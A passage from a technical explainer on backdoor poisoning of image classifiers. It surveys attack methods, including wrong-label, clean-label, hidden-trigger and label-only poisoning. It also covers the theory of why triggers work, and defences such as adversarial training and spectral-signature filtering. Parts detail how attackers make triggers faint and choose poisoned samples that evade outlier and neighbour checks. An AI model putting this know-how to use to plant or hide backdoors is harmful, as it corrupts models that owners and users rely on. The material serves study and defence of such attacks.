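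√(40² + 2.9²) ≈ 40.1

so the noise moves the photograph only about a quarter of one percent further from the average.

A similar argument covers the faint glasses. Let x be a face, g the same face with glasses at full strength, and m the average image. The poisoned image is 0.8x + 0.2g, and its distance from m satisfies

‖0.8x + 0.2g − m‖ ≤ 0.8‖x − m‖ + 0.2‖g − m‖

If glasses at full strength would move a face image 10% further from the average, the faint glasses move it at most 2% further. Some unpoisoned photographs are much further from the average than that because they have a bright window in the background.

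A small mark can have little effect on distance even at full strength. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose a handwritten digit has a squared distance of 50 from the average digit. Lighting up one dark pixel in the corner raises this to 51, increasing the distance by about 1%. The corner is dark in every clean image, so anyone who knew to look at that pixel would find all the poisoned digits. They are extreme outliers in one of the 784 coordinates, but most of their distance from the average comes from the other 783.

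The test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many poisoned samples it involved. Five noisy copies of one photograph all lie at almost the same distance from the average, so removing the furthest 5% of samples would leave them all in unless the photograph was in that 5%. If the poisoned samples were 57 different faces at ordinary distances, the same step would remove about three on average, and the chance of removing none would be about 5%. The result does agree with the calculation above, which gives no reason to expect these samples to lie unusually far out.

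Counting the images under each name would not have revealed the poisoning either. The number of images per person already varied so much in the clean data that a few dozen extra images of one person would not have stood out.

### Correct labels

A person would recognise these samples much more easily than the distance test does, because the labels are plainly false. Turner and colleagues showed that a defender doesn't need to look at many images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss of 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned in the style of *BadNets*. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. Somebody checking those 300 images would soon notice several pictures of other things labelled "bird", all with the same pattern in the corner.

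The obvious way to avoid wrong labels is to put the mark only on images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", the attacker marks some bird images and leaves their labels alone. Turner and colleagues tried this, and it hardly worked. Even when they marked 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class (25% of the class and 2.5% of the whole set), the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

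The reason is that a network learns more from an image when it gives a low probability to the image's label in the training set. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is that probability, a training step pushes up the label's score in proportion to 1 − p. If a network that has learned to recognize birds gives a marked bird a probability of 0.99 for "bird", then 1 − p is only 0.01, and the image does little to link the mark to the label. If the probability were only 0.05, 1 − p would be 0.95, and the push would be 95 times as large. The mark is the same in every poisoned image, so these pushes add up and the network comes to rely on the mark.

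In a wrong-label attack, every poisoned image is difficult in this way, because only the mark supports the label "bird" in a picture of a truck. To get the same effect with correct labels, Turner and colleagues made the birds harder to recognize. One method used an image generator to shift each picture slightly towards another class. The other turned the pictures into adversarial examples for a separately trained classifier. The researchers limited the changes so that the images they inspected still matched their labels, and then added the mark.

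The second method worked better. With only 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole training set), the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. Clean accuracy did not noticeably change except when all 5,000 images of the target class were poisoned. In that case, the network relied entirely on the mark to recognize the class and misclassified every unmarked test image of that class.

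However, the attack fails if the image's own content is too hard to make out. Turner and colleagues added random noise to marked images of dogs and found that a little noise strengthened the attack, while a lot made it fail. They suggest that a network can classify a very blurry or noisy image correctly while relying only weakly on the mark, because nothing else in the image indicates a different class. When the attacker later puts the mark on a clear photograph of a truck, the truck's features easily outweigh it. Adversarial changes work better because they add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to give the mark more weight than those features.

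In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that existing correct-label attacks worked much less well on computer-generated training images than on photographs. The reason may be that the content of a generated image still helps a model recognize the correct label after the attacker has altered the image. They measured this as the average probability that a clean model gives to the correct label of an altered image. A lower value should mean a stronger attack. In one dataset, the value was 0.45 for generated images and 0.33 for photographs, which fits this explanation. In a dataset of pets, the values were 0.30 and 0.29, so the measure can't account for much of a difference there.

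Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss of 300 poisoned car images during training. It was about the same as the loss of clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the mark from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The network had therefore learned to recognize these cars only by the mark.

Checking the labels would not help a defender when the poisoned images are labeled correctly. A classifier trained on trusted data might still have a high loss on these images, because the attacker altered them to be hard for such a classifier. But a person inspecting them would see, for example, a slightly odd bird labeled "bird", and many unpoisoned images with high loss look like that too.

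A conspicuous mark may still reveal the attack, so Turner and colleagues made it fainter, changing the brightness of its pixels by only 16 levels out of 255. They also repeated it in all four corners, because training programs often flip and crop images at random, which had made a mark in one corner almost useless. With at least 300 poisoned images, the attack succeeded even though the images looked much like the originals. As with the sunglasses, the attacker could use a stronger trigger after training. Wherever the faint mark worked more than 20% of the time, the fully visible mark worked nearly 100% of the time.

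An attacker can leave the trigger out of the training set. Goldblum and colleagues describe the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, in which Saha and colleagues slightly altered images of the target class so that the network's representations of them were close to its representations of images with the trigger. The network learns to give the target label to inputs with such representations, so it later gives that label to images with the trigger. Someone looking through the training set would find no false labels and no repeated mark.

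### False labels on untouched images

An attacker may instead control the labels but not the images. Dataset builders often pay anonymous crowd workers to label pictures, and a dishonest group of workers could submit false labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that false labels alone can be enough to plant a backdoor.

The main trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Changing 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, or 2%, made a network give the target label to 99.4% of trucks with the pattern. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With 300 false labels, the success rate was 54.9%. The method did much worse with a trigger that changed three pixels, reaching a success rate of 29.9% with 1,500 false labels.

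A network can learn a trigger that appears in none of its training images, because each sample changes the network's parameters slightly and different samples can produce similar changes. Jha and colleagues first trained a network with an ordinary backdoor, using marked images. They then searched for labels that would make training on clean images change the parameters in nearly the same way as training on the marked ones. A network trained with those labels ends up similar to the backdoored one.

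The choice of images matters a great deal. When Jha and colleagues gave the target label to randomly chosen trucks, they needed about ten times as many false labels as when they selected the images deliberately. Choosing the images whose pixels best matched the trigger was hardly better than choosing at random, so pixel-by-pixel comparison can't detect whatever links the mislabelled images to the trigger. That link also isn't specific to one network, since 1,500 false labels chosen for one architecture gave a 98% success rate on another.

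In such an attack, every image is genuine and every label belongs in the dataset, but some images are paired with the wrong label. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied how well a defender could find these wrong pairings. They used 1,500 false labels, or 3% of the training set. The attack got trucks classified as deer with a 99.7% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

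One of their checks counts how many of an image's nearest neighbors have a different label from it. Which images are neighbors depends on the network that supplies the representations, so Dey and Islam kept the check the same and changed only the network. They measured the result by the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, for which guessing would give 0.5. In an attack that turned dogs into cats, the check scored

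- 0.546 with the network trained on the poisoned labels;
- 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels;
- 0.995 with a network trained on the correct labels, which a defender would not normally have.

The first network had learned to fit the false labels, so its representations no longer showed that the labels were false. DINOv2 was not trained on those labels. But it already separates CIFAR-10's classes very well, and Dey and Islam warn that it might not do so for unfamiliar images such as medical scans.

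How far a false label stands out also depends on the two classes. Dey and Islam used DINOv2 for a related check that compares each image with the average of every class. They removed the most suspicious images and trained the network again. For trucks and deer, removing 2,981 images cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. For dogs and cats, removing 2,728 images cut it from 94.7% to 24.3%. Dogs look more like cats than trucks look like deer. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs that could be labeled "cat" and still agree with at least half of their neighbors, but no trucks that could be labeled "deer" and do the same.

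An attacker who knows about the check can exploit such images. When Dey and Islam had the attacker mislabel only dog images chosen to evade the class-average check, the check found just 1.4% of them. But this restriction left the attacker fewer images to choose from and weakened the backdoor.

A false label is abnormal only in combination with its image, so a person has to compare the two to notice it. The label "deer", for example, is correct for some images. The table lists what the attacker changes in each kind of attack and what would look abnormal to a person inspecting the sample.

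| Poisoned samples | What the attacker changes | What looks abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a visible mark and a false label | Input and label | Input and combination |
| Noisy copies of one face under another name | Input and label | Combination |
| Faces with faint glasses under another name | Input and label | Combination |
| Altered images with a visible mark and a correct label | Input | Input |
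| Altered images with a faint mark or hidden trigger and a correct label | Input | None visibly |
| Untouched images with a false label | Label | Combination |

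## Why a classifier can learn the trigger without losing accuracy

Most of the backdoored image classifiers kept nearly all of their accuracy on clean images. The reason is easier to see in a classifier with only two inputs, which can also learn a backdoor and keep nearly all of its accuracy on clean data.

Suppose each clean point has x₁ = −1 or +1, and x₂ is always 0. The label is the sign of x₁. The training set contains 1,000 such points, half with each label. An attacker adds 50 points with x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 and the label +1, so the trigger is x₂ = 1 and the target label is +1.

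A linear classifier multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up to get a score, here w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and answers with the score's sign. The score x₁ + 2x₂ has the right sign for every point:

| Points | x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₁ + 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clean | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 500 clean | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 50 poisoned | −1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

Because x₂ is 0 at every clean point, the weight w₂ doesn't affect how clean points are classified. The poisoned points only require w₂ to be larger than w₁, so the classifier can fit them without getting any clean points wrong. A classifier that ignored x₂ would make 50 training errors, so training that minimizes errors will produce the backdoor.

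Now suppose the attacker gives the 50 points the same false label but leaves x₂ at 0. They are then identical to 500 clean points labeled −1, so any classifier must give all 550 the same label. Predicting −1 produces 50 training errors, while predicting +1 misclassifies half of the clean data. Training will therefore produce a classifier that predicts −1, and the attack will fail. Guarantees on average clean loss limit the damage from contradictory labels like these, but the trigger attack does not change the average clean loss.

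Real data can come close to the example. When Khan and Abusaqer poisoned 20% of a training set of clothing images, a linear classifier gave the target label to more than 99% of test images with the trigger. Its clean accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points, the largest drop for any classifier in their backdoor experiments.

### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) builds a general theory around this idea. Manoj's 2025 thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, restates the theory with one improved result.

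In this setting, there are two labels, and clean inputs come from a distribution D. A true rule h* gives the correct label for every input. The learner chooses from a fixed class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and picks one with the fewest training errors. H includes h*, so at least one classifier in H makes no errors on clean training data.

The attacker knows D and h*, and chooses a target label t, a trigger T and a number m. The trigger may be conspicuous, but it must not change an input's true label. The attacker draws m random inputs whose true label isn't t, adds the trigger, labels them t and puts them in the training set. The theory therefore covers only wrong-label attacks. An attack succeeds if two conditions hold, however many clean samples the learner has:

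- Some classifier in H fits all the clean and poisoned samples without error.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned classifier ĥ satisfies Pr[ĥ(T(x)) = t | h*(x) ≠ t] ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability in the second condition is the attack success rate.

Whether such an attack exists depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is the number of separate sets of inputs that the learner could label in any way at all while still labeling clean data correctly. Formally, it is the largest k for which there are non-empty, non-overlapping sets X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some ĥ in H satisfies

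ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D.

For backdoors, the only sets that matter are those the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs of the other class. In the two-input example, the set containing only (−1, 1) is one of these. The score x₁ + 2x₂ labels this point +1 and the score x₁ labels it −1, and both classify all clean points correctly, so the capacity is at least one.

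Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity is at least one, a successful attack exists, and the number of poisoned samples it needs is of order

(1/ε) · (VC(H) + log(1/δ))

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a class H of classifiers, written VC(H), is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is, and memorization capacity cannot exceed it. If the memorization capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

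The number of clean samples does not appear in the formula. If an owner collects a hundred times as much clean data, the same number of poisoned samples still works, at about a hundredth of the poisoning rate. In mean estimation, by contrast, the worst-case error shrinks as the adversary's share of the data falls. Enough clean samples could override poisoned samples that contradicted them, but here the classifier can fit both.

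They also prove the converse, that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. Suppose an attack did succeed, and consider the set of all inputs of the other class with the trigger added. If clean data sometimes fell in this set, the backdoored classifier would mislabel those inputs and lose accuracy. If clean data never fell there, the true rule and the backdoored classifier would label the set differently but both label clean data correctly, so the capacity would be at least one.

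### Which problems leave room for a trigger

The two-input example extends to any number of inputs. If the clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. For example, suppose a linear classifier distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, and 100 of the 784 pixels are dark in every clean image. The clean images then occupy at most 684 dimensions, so the classifier can learn at least 100 separate backdoors, one for each dark pixel.

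The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are unused. If the clean data use only a small number s of the d dimensions, a random trigger lies almost entirely in the others, where the clean data are always zero. If the trigger has length 1, the part within those s dimensions has a length of about √(s/d), or 0.1 when s is 100 and d is 10,000. This part won't change any true label if all clean points are further than that from the boundary between the classes. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works if d is at least of order s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean point. Manoj's thesis lowers this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ².

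In other problems, a classifier can't learn a trigger without losing accuracy on clean data. Suppose clean data fill a disc evenly, a straight line through the center separates the two labels, and the learner considers only lines through the center. To mislabel a triggered point, the learner has to rotate the line, and any rotation puts some clean points on the wrong side, so the capacity is zero. A rotation of one degree mislabels two thin wedges that hold 2/360 of the data, or about 0.6%. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is also zero for convex regions in any number of dimensions, provided that every small ball in the region has some chance of containing clean data.

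However, this rules out only a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data at all. Suppose a trigger could shift points out of the disc, parallel to the line, by 100 times the disc's radius. Seen from the center, all the triggered points would lie within 0.6 degrees of the line. Rotating the line by that much would give every triggered point the target label and mislabel only about 0.3% of clean data, a loss few owners would notice. With 1,000 clean samples, that is about three errors, so a few dozen poisoned samples would be enough for the rotation to reduce the total number of training errors.

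Even when the data fill the whole space, a learner that allows more flexible rules can be vulnerable. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true label switches once, at 0.5, but the learner allows rules that switch up to 11 times. Such a rule can mislabel five isolated points, using two extra switches for each. These points have probability zero, so mislabeling them does not change accuracy on clean data. Memorization capacity therefore depends on both the data and the class of classifiers.

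A learner with some prior knowledge can exclude every classifier that fits both the clean and the poisoned data. In the two-input example, every clean point is at distance 1 from the boundary. Suppose the learner requires every score to be at least 1 in the direction of the label, and limits the length of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) to 1. The weights (1, 0) meet both requirements on the clean data. But the poisoned points need w₂ ≥ w₁ + 1 ≥ 2, which makes the vector at least √5 ≈ 2.2 long. No permitted classifier fits all the data, so some training loss remains, and the learner can tell from it that something is wrong. Manoj and Blum prove a general version only for triggers no longer than the distance γ, and the learner has to know γ for the clean data in advance.

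### Revealing a backdoor with adversarial training

In adversarial training, the learner requires the classifier to be right about each training sample and also about every altered version of it that an attacker might produce. The quantity to minimize is the robust loss, the share of samples for which at least one allowed change leads to a wrong answer:

robust loss of ĥ on S = average over (x, y) in S of [ 1 if ĥ(T(x)) ≠ y for some allowed T, otherwise 0 ]

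The allowed changes include leaving the input alone.

In the two-input example, adversarial training requires the clean point (−1, 0) to keep its label −1 after the trigger moves it to (−1, 1). But the poisoned points at (−1, 1) are labeled +1, so the labels conflict, just as they did with the false labels at x₂ = 0. Since there are 500 clean points and only 50 poisoned ones, the best classifier ignores x₂ and has no backdoor. Its robust loss is 50/1,050, or 4.8%. With clean data, the loss could have been zero.

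Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough samples, a learner can defeat the attacker by minimizing robust loss on the training set. If the minimum is small, the resulting classifier resists every allowed trigger. If it is large, the learner rejects the training set as corrupted. The proof assumes that the learner knows which triggers are possible and can find the minimum, which may take an impractical amount of computation.

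They tried an approximate version on handwritten digits, with a faint X in the top left corner as the trigger and 0 as the target label. They allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three columns are for adversarial training.

| Poisoning rate (whole set) | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success | Error on clean test digits | Robust loss on training set |
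|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 6% | 41% |

Adversarial training prevented the backdoor almost completely, even with 30% poisoned data. It was less useful for detecting poisoning, because the robust loss was already 9% without any, and an owner with no clean data for comparison might not find 13% suspicious. Each figure is also an estimate from 5,000 training images and could be off by about two points. An attack like Turner and colleagues' on CIFAR-10, with 0.15% poisoned images, would probably raise the robust loss by too little to notice. Manoj and Blum chose handwritten digits partly because networks can become fairly robust on them, so the results may be worse for harder images.

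### Filtering and robust learning

Many defences try to delete the poisoned samples and then train on the rest. An alternative would be a training method that tolerates the poisoned samples. Manoj and Blum show that, in their setting, the two problems are about equally hard.

Suppose a filter keeps nearly all the clean samples and removes enough poisoned ones for some classifier to have a low robust loss on what remains. If at most a third of the training set was poisoned, adversarial training on the remaining samples gives a classifier that resists the triggers.

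For the other direction, suppose a method can learn a robust classifier directly from poisoned data. The owner can turn it into a filter:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Have each classifier label the other half, and delete every sample where its answer differs from the given label.

A robust classifier gives triggered inputs their true labels, so a filter can remove poisoned emails by deleting those whose training labels differ from the classifier's predictions. If 100 of 10,000 emails are poisoned and the classifier is wrong about 2% of clean emails and 2% of triggered ones, the filter would delete about 98 of the poisoned emails and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. Adversarial training on the remaining emails again gives a robust classifier, assumed here to have the same error rates.

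This second result holds when at most a sixth of the training set is poisoned. The original method must also tolerate twice the actual poisoning rate, because one half may receive more than its share of poisoned samples. These requirements are one reason the two problems are only nearly equivalent. The other is that both conversions use adversarial training, so they are practical only where a learner can minimize the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and certain simple sets of allowed changes.

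The filter finds poisoned samples by their labels, not by how unusual their inputs are. These samples are outliers in that a good model has a high loss on them, but the owner must solve the robust learning problem to get such a model.

### What carries over to deep networks

Manoj and Blum note that their results do not automatically apply to deep networks. Their proofs use VC dimension to show that a classifier with no training errors will also do well on new inputs. This argument can't explain why deep networks do well on new inputs, because these networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

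That flexibility means networks almost certainly have the capacity to learn a backdoor, but it doesn't show that training will use that capacity as the attacker intends. A network could memorize 75 poisoned images individually, from unrelated details, and never link the mark to the target label. The theory rules this out for a simple class of classifiers with enough poisoned samples. For a large network, "enough" could mean millions of samples, whereas Turner and colleagues succeeded with 75. The two results are consistent because the formula gives a sufficient number of samples rather than the minimum needed, but the formula explains little about why so few are enough.

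Other assumptions fail too. Real datasets contain accidental labeling errors, so a rule that fits all the clean data may not exist. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest possible training error, and adversarial training can only approximate the robust loss for neural networks. An owner also rarely knows which triggers are possible. For example, the 0.3 limit in the digit experiment would not cover a bright yellow square on a stop sign.

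### Where the trigger must lie

In Manoj and Blum's theory, a classifier can learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy only if the triggered inputs lie where clean data never occur. Most real data have no such sharp boundary and instead become gradually rarer. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyze this case in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. In their setup, the attacker selects each training sample with probability ρ, adds the same vector η to its input and gives it the target label. They count the attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's average losses on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as the clean loss of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

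For losses such as absolute error, their upper limits take the form

loss on clean inputs ≤ (r + C·h) / (1 − ρ)

loss on triggered inputs ≤ (r + C·h) / ρ

Here r is the model's loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and C is a constant. For many learning methods, r goes to zero as the amount of data grows. The remaining term, h, measures overlap as the share of clean inputs in a class that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. The limits assume that clean data become rarer with distance from the mean, and that the trigger is long enough relative to any component it has in the direction from one class to the other.

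If the clean data are normally distributed, h is 32% when the trigger is four standard deviations long, measured by the spread of clean data in the trigger's direction. It is 4.6% at eight standard deviations and 0.006% at sixteen. Because h depends on the trigger's length relative to this spread, the attacker's best choice for a given length is the direction in which clean data vary least. Wang and colleagues prove this for normal data.

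For normally distributed data, the required trigger length grows as √(ln n), where n is the number of training samples, because the overlap has to shrink along with the loss of a model without the backdoor. This growth is slow: going from a thousand samples to a million raises the required length by only about 41%. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. In the two-input example, x₂ = 0.001 is enough, with a weight w₂ more than a thousand times w₁. This may explain why triggers too faint for people to see can succeed, since images typically vary very little in many directions.

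The experimental results are consistent with this, though some of the experiments are weak tests. With two normally distributed classes in a plane, triggers worked best at right angles to the line between the class means. That was also the direction of least variance, so the experiment can't show which of the two properties made the triggers effective. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value of a square trigger in the corner from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased the attack success rate from 87% to 99%.

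A stronger training trigger can make an attack less successful if the attacker can't use the trigger at full strength later. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) holds the test trigger fixed and varies the training trigger. It confirms that the direction of least variance is best, but finds that attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks and then falls. The fall can happen because the model can fit a stronger trigger with a smaller weight. In the two-input example, if the poisoned points have x₂ = 10, a weight of w₂ = 0.2 is enough to fit them when w₁ = 1. A test input with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1 then scores −0.8 and keeps its correct label. Flynn and colleagues prove the result for linear models and saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' successful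 attack, which used faint sunglasses in training and full-strength ones afterwards.

Wang and colleagues keep the poisoning rate fixed and do not address what happens as it approaches zero. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong the trigger must be at each poisoning rate for a small model. The clean data come from two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class, and the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. For a linear classifier, the required trigger strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier also has a squared term aligned with the trigger, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Squaring helps because it magnifies a large shift much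 more than the ordinary variation in clean data. In both cases, the loss of clean accuracy is of order π², which is negligible for small π.

Seddik and Seddik assume that the squared term is perfectly aligned with the trigger. When they trained the term's direction too, its alignment reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. Networks that learned their own features needed weaker triggers than networks with fixed features, at every poisoning rate they tried, on three standard image datasets. This suggests that theories based on linear classifiers underestimate how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor in a deep network.

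### Effective triggers and outliers

When a trigger lies where clean data are rare, the poisoned samples are outliers in the trigger's direction. But a defender who doesn't know that direction may still be unable to find them by distance, as with the bright corner pixel on handwritten digits.

Suppose clean inputs have 10,000 independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. A trigger that adds 0.16 to the first coordinate shifts it by 16 standard deviations, far beyond any clean value. Yet the input's distance from the mean, normally about 100, grows by only about 0.0001.

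Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation does not reliably separate poisoned inputs from clean ones. A poisoned input then has a squared distance of about 10,256, compared with 10,000 for a typical clean one. But the squared distance of clean inputs has a standard deviation of about 141, so roughly 4% of them lie further out than a typical poisoned input. If 1% of a large training set consists of clean inputs with this trigger added, a defender who removed the furthest 4% would remove about seven clean inputs for every poisoned one and miss about half of the poisoned ones.

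A search for excess variance, as in robust mean estimation, could still detect the poisoned samples as a group. If they make up 1% of the whole set, they raise the variance of the rescaled coordinate from 1 to about 3.5.

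## Poisoned images as a group in the network's representation

Poisoned samples that look ordinary one at a time can still, as a group, raise the variance of a class in one direction. Tran and colleagues couldn't find this excess variance in the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs. They did find it in the representations that a network computes after training on the same photographs, where it was large enough to expose nearly all of the poisoned images in most of their experiments.

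### Why training makes the trigger stand out

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three color values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, and a one-pixel trigger changes only three of them. As with distance, the ordinary differences between photographs far outweigh this change. Tran and colleagues switched off the random flips and crops that move the trigger during training, but the signal in the pixels was still too weak to identify the poisoned images.

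Training strengthens the signal because the trigger is the only part of a wrongly labeled image that supports its label. Suppose a classifier's score for each class is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A picture of a truck without the trigger might score 10 points higher for "truck" than for "deer". To give "deer" a probability of 99% once the trigger is added (considering only these two classes), the classifier has to score "deer" ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 points higher than "truck". The trigger must therefore change the difference between the scores by 14.6 points, and it can do this only by changing the representation. The required change is about the same for all the poisoned trucks, so a strong response to the trigger in one direction reduces the loss on all of them.

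Tran and colleagues offer this kind of reasoning as an intuition, not a proof. The network has to classify both real deer and marked trucks as "deer", so an inner layer could in principle give the two groups nearly the same representation. Whether the groups have distinct representations depends on the network, the layer and the attack.

### The algorithm

Tran and colleagues call the excess variance a spectral signature, because it shows up in the spectrum of the covariance matrix, the list of variances along the data's main directions. Their algorithm works as follows:

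1. Train a network on the suspect training set.
2. Take all the images with one label and compute their representations at a chosen inner layer.
3. Subtract the average representation of the class from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector v of the resulting matrix, which is the direction in which the representations vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is its representation and R̄ is the class average.
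6. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the owner expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The owner needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label. If the limit is 500, the algorithm removes 750 images from each class, and most of the removed images will be clean.

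Unlike the filtering algorithm for estimating a mean, this one doesn't check whether the variance is higher than it should be. Every class has a direction of greatest variance, so the algorithm removes images from clean classes too. A related method, activation clustering, splits the representations of a class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two methods for medical images, points out that the clustering step always finds two clusters, even in a class with no poisoned samples. Its remedy is to ignore the smaller cluster if it contains more than 35% of the class, which reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

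### Coherent and scattered outliers

To see when the top direction will reveal the poisoned images, let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones. Their covariance matrices are Σ_D and Σ_W, Δ is the difference between their means, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The covariance of the mixture F is

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

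The first two terms average the spread within each group. The third comes from the distance between the groups. The mean of the mixture lies ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned mean, so the distance adds

(1 − ε)·ε²‖Δ‖² + ε·(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance along Δ, and nothing at right angles to it.

Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the groups if neither has a variance above σ² in any direction and

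‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some cutoff along the top direction then has fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples below it. If σ = 1, the two means must be at least √120 ≈ 11 units apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 35 units apart when 0.5% is. A smaller group has to be further away because each of its members adds only a little to the variance of the class.

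The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the representations have 64 dimensions, clean points have a variance of 1 in each, and 5% of the points are outliers. If the outliers all shift 11 units in the same direction, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 6.7. If each outlier shifts 11 units in its own random direction, they add about the same total variance, but it is spread over 64 dimensions at about 0.09 in each. That increase would be easy to miss, because with 5,000 clean points, chance alone raises the measured variance in the most variable direction to about 1.24.

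A test can therefore detect coherent outliers, which share a direction, even when it misses scattered ones. In 64 dimensions, a defender could find either kind by distance, because clean points lie about 8 units from the mean and the outliers about 13.6. In 4,096 dimensions, clean points lie about 64 units from the mean and the outliers about 65, and roughly one clean point in eleven lies further out than a typical outlier. Distance is a poor test for both kinds there, but the coherent outliers still add 5.7 to the variance in a single direction. Similarly, in Tran and colleagues' data, the lengths of the poisoned and clean representations overlapped substantially, but their positions along the top direction were clearly separate.

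A coherent group that lies too close to detect has little effect on an estimate of the mean. At the distance required by Tran and colleagues' condition, a group moves the class mean by only ε‖Δ‖, which is 0.55 when ε is 5% and 0.17 when ε is 0.5%. A closer group moves the mean even less, but the network could still learn from it to respond to a trigger, and the condition gives no protection against that.

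### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues attacked a standard image network with wrong-label samples. For each attack, they chose a source class and a target class, such as planes and birds, and a trigger, which was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. They added the trigger to 250 or 500 source-class images, about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set, and put these among the 5,000 clean images of the target class.

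They measured how much two of these attacks changed the variance of the target class. Each singular value measures the spread of the representations in one direction, and its square divided by the number of images is the variance in that direction.

| Images in the class | Largest singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and marked planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
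| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and marked cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The poisoned images raised the largest singular value by 35% for birds and 85% for cats, but the second largest by only 8% and 16%. Most of the added variance was therefore in one direction, as the theory predicts for coherent outliers.

The groups were nevertheless closer together than the theory requires. Adding the marked planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them among 5,500 images, their mean was about 68 units from that of the clean birds. The variance of the clean birds in their most variable direction was about 1,194²/5,000 ≈ 285, so the condition would require a distance of √(6 × 285/0.091) ≈ 137 units. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it has to cover every distribution with bounded variance.

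Tran and colleagues report 36 runs, with 18 backdoors at two poisoning rates each. Before removal, the attack success rate was between 74.2% and 99.9%. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in 20 runs and left at most seven poisoned images in each of another 12. After retraining, the success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. The highest success rate after retraining was 8.3%, for a trigger that made a clean network give the target label 8.0% of the time. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%.

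The algorithm missed the most poisoned images when the backdoor was weakest. In the run where the backdoor's success rate was 74.2%, it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, and in one with a rate of 83.3% it missed 24. In the runs with a rate above 98%, it never missed more than four. This fits the explanation that the signature exists because the network amplifies the trigger, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger amplifies it less. Even with those 57 images left in the training set, the success rate after retraining was only 2.0%.

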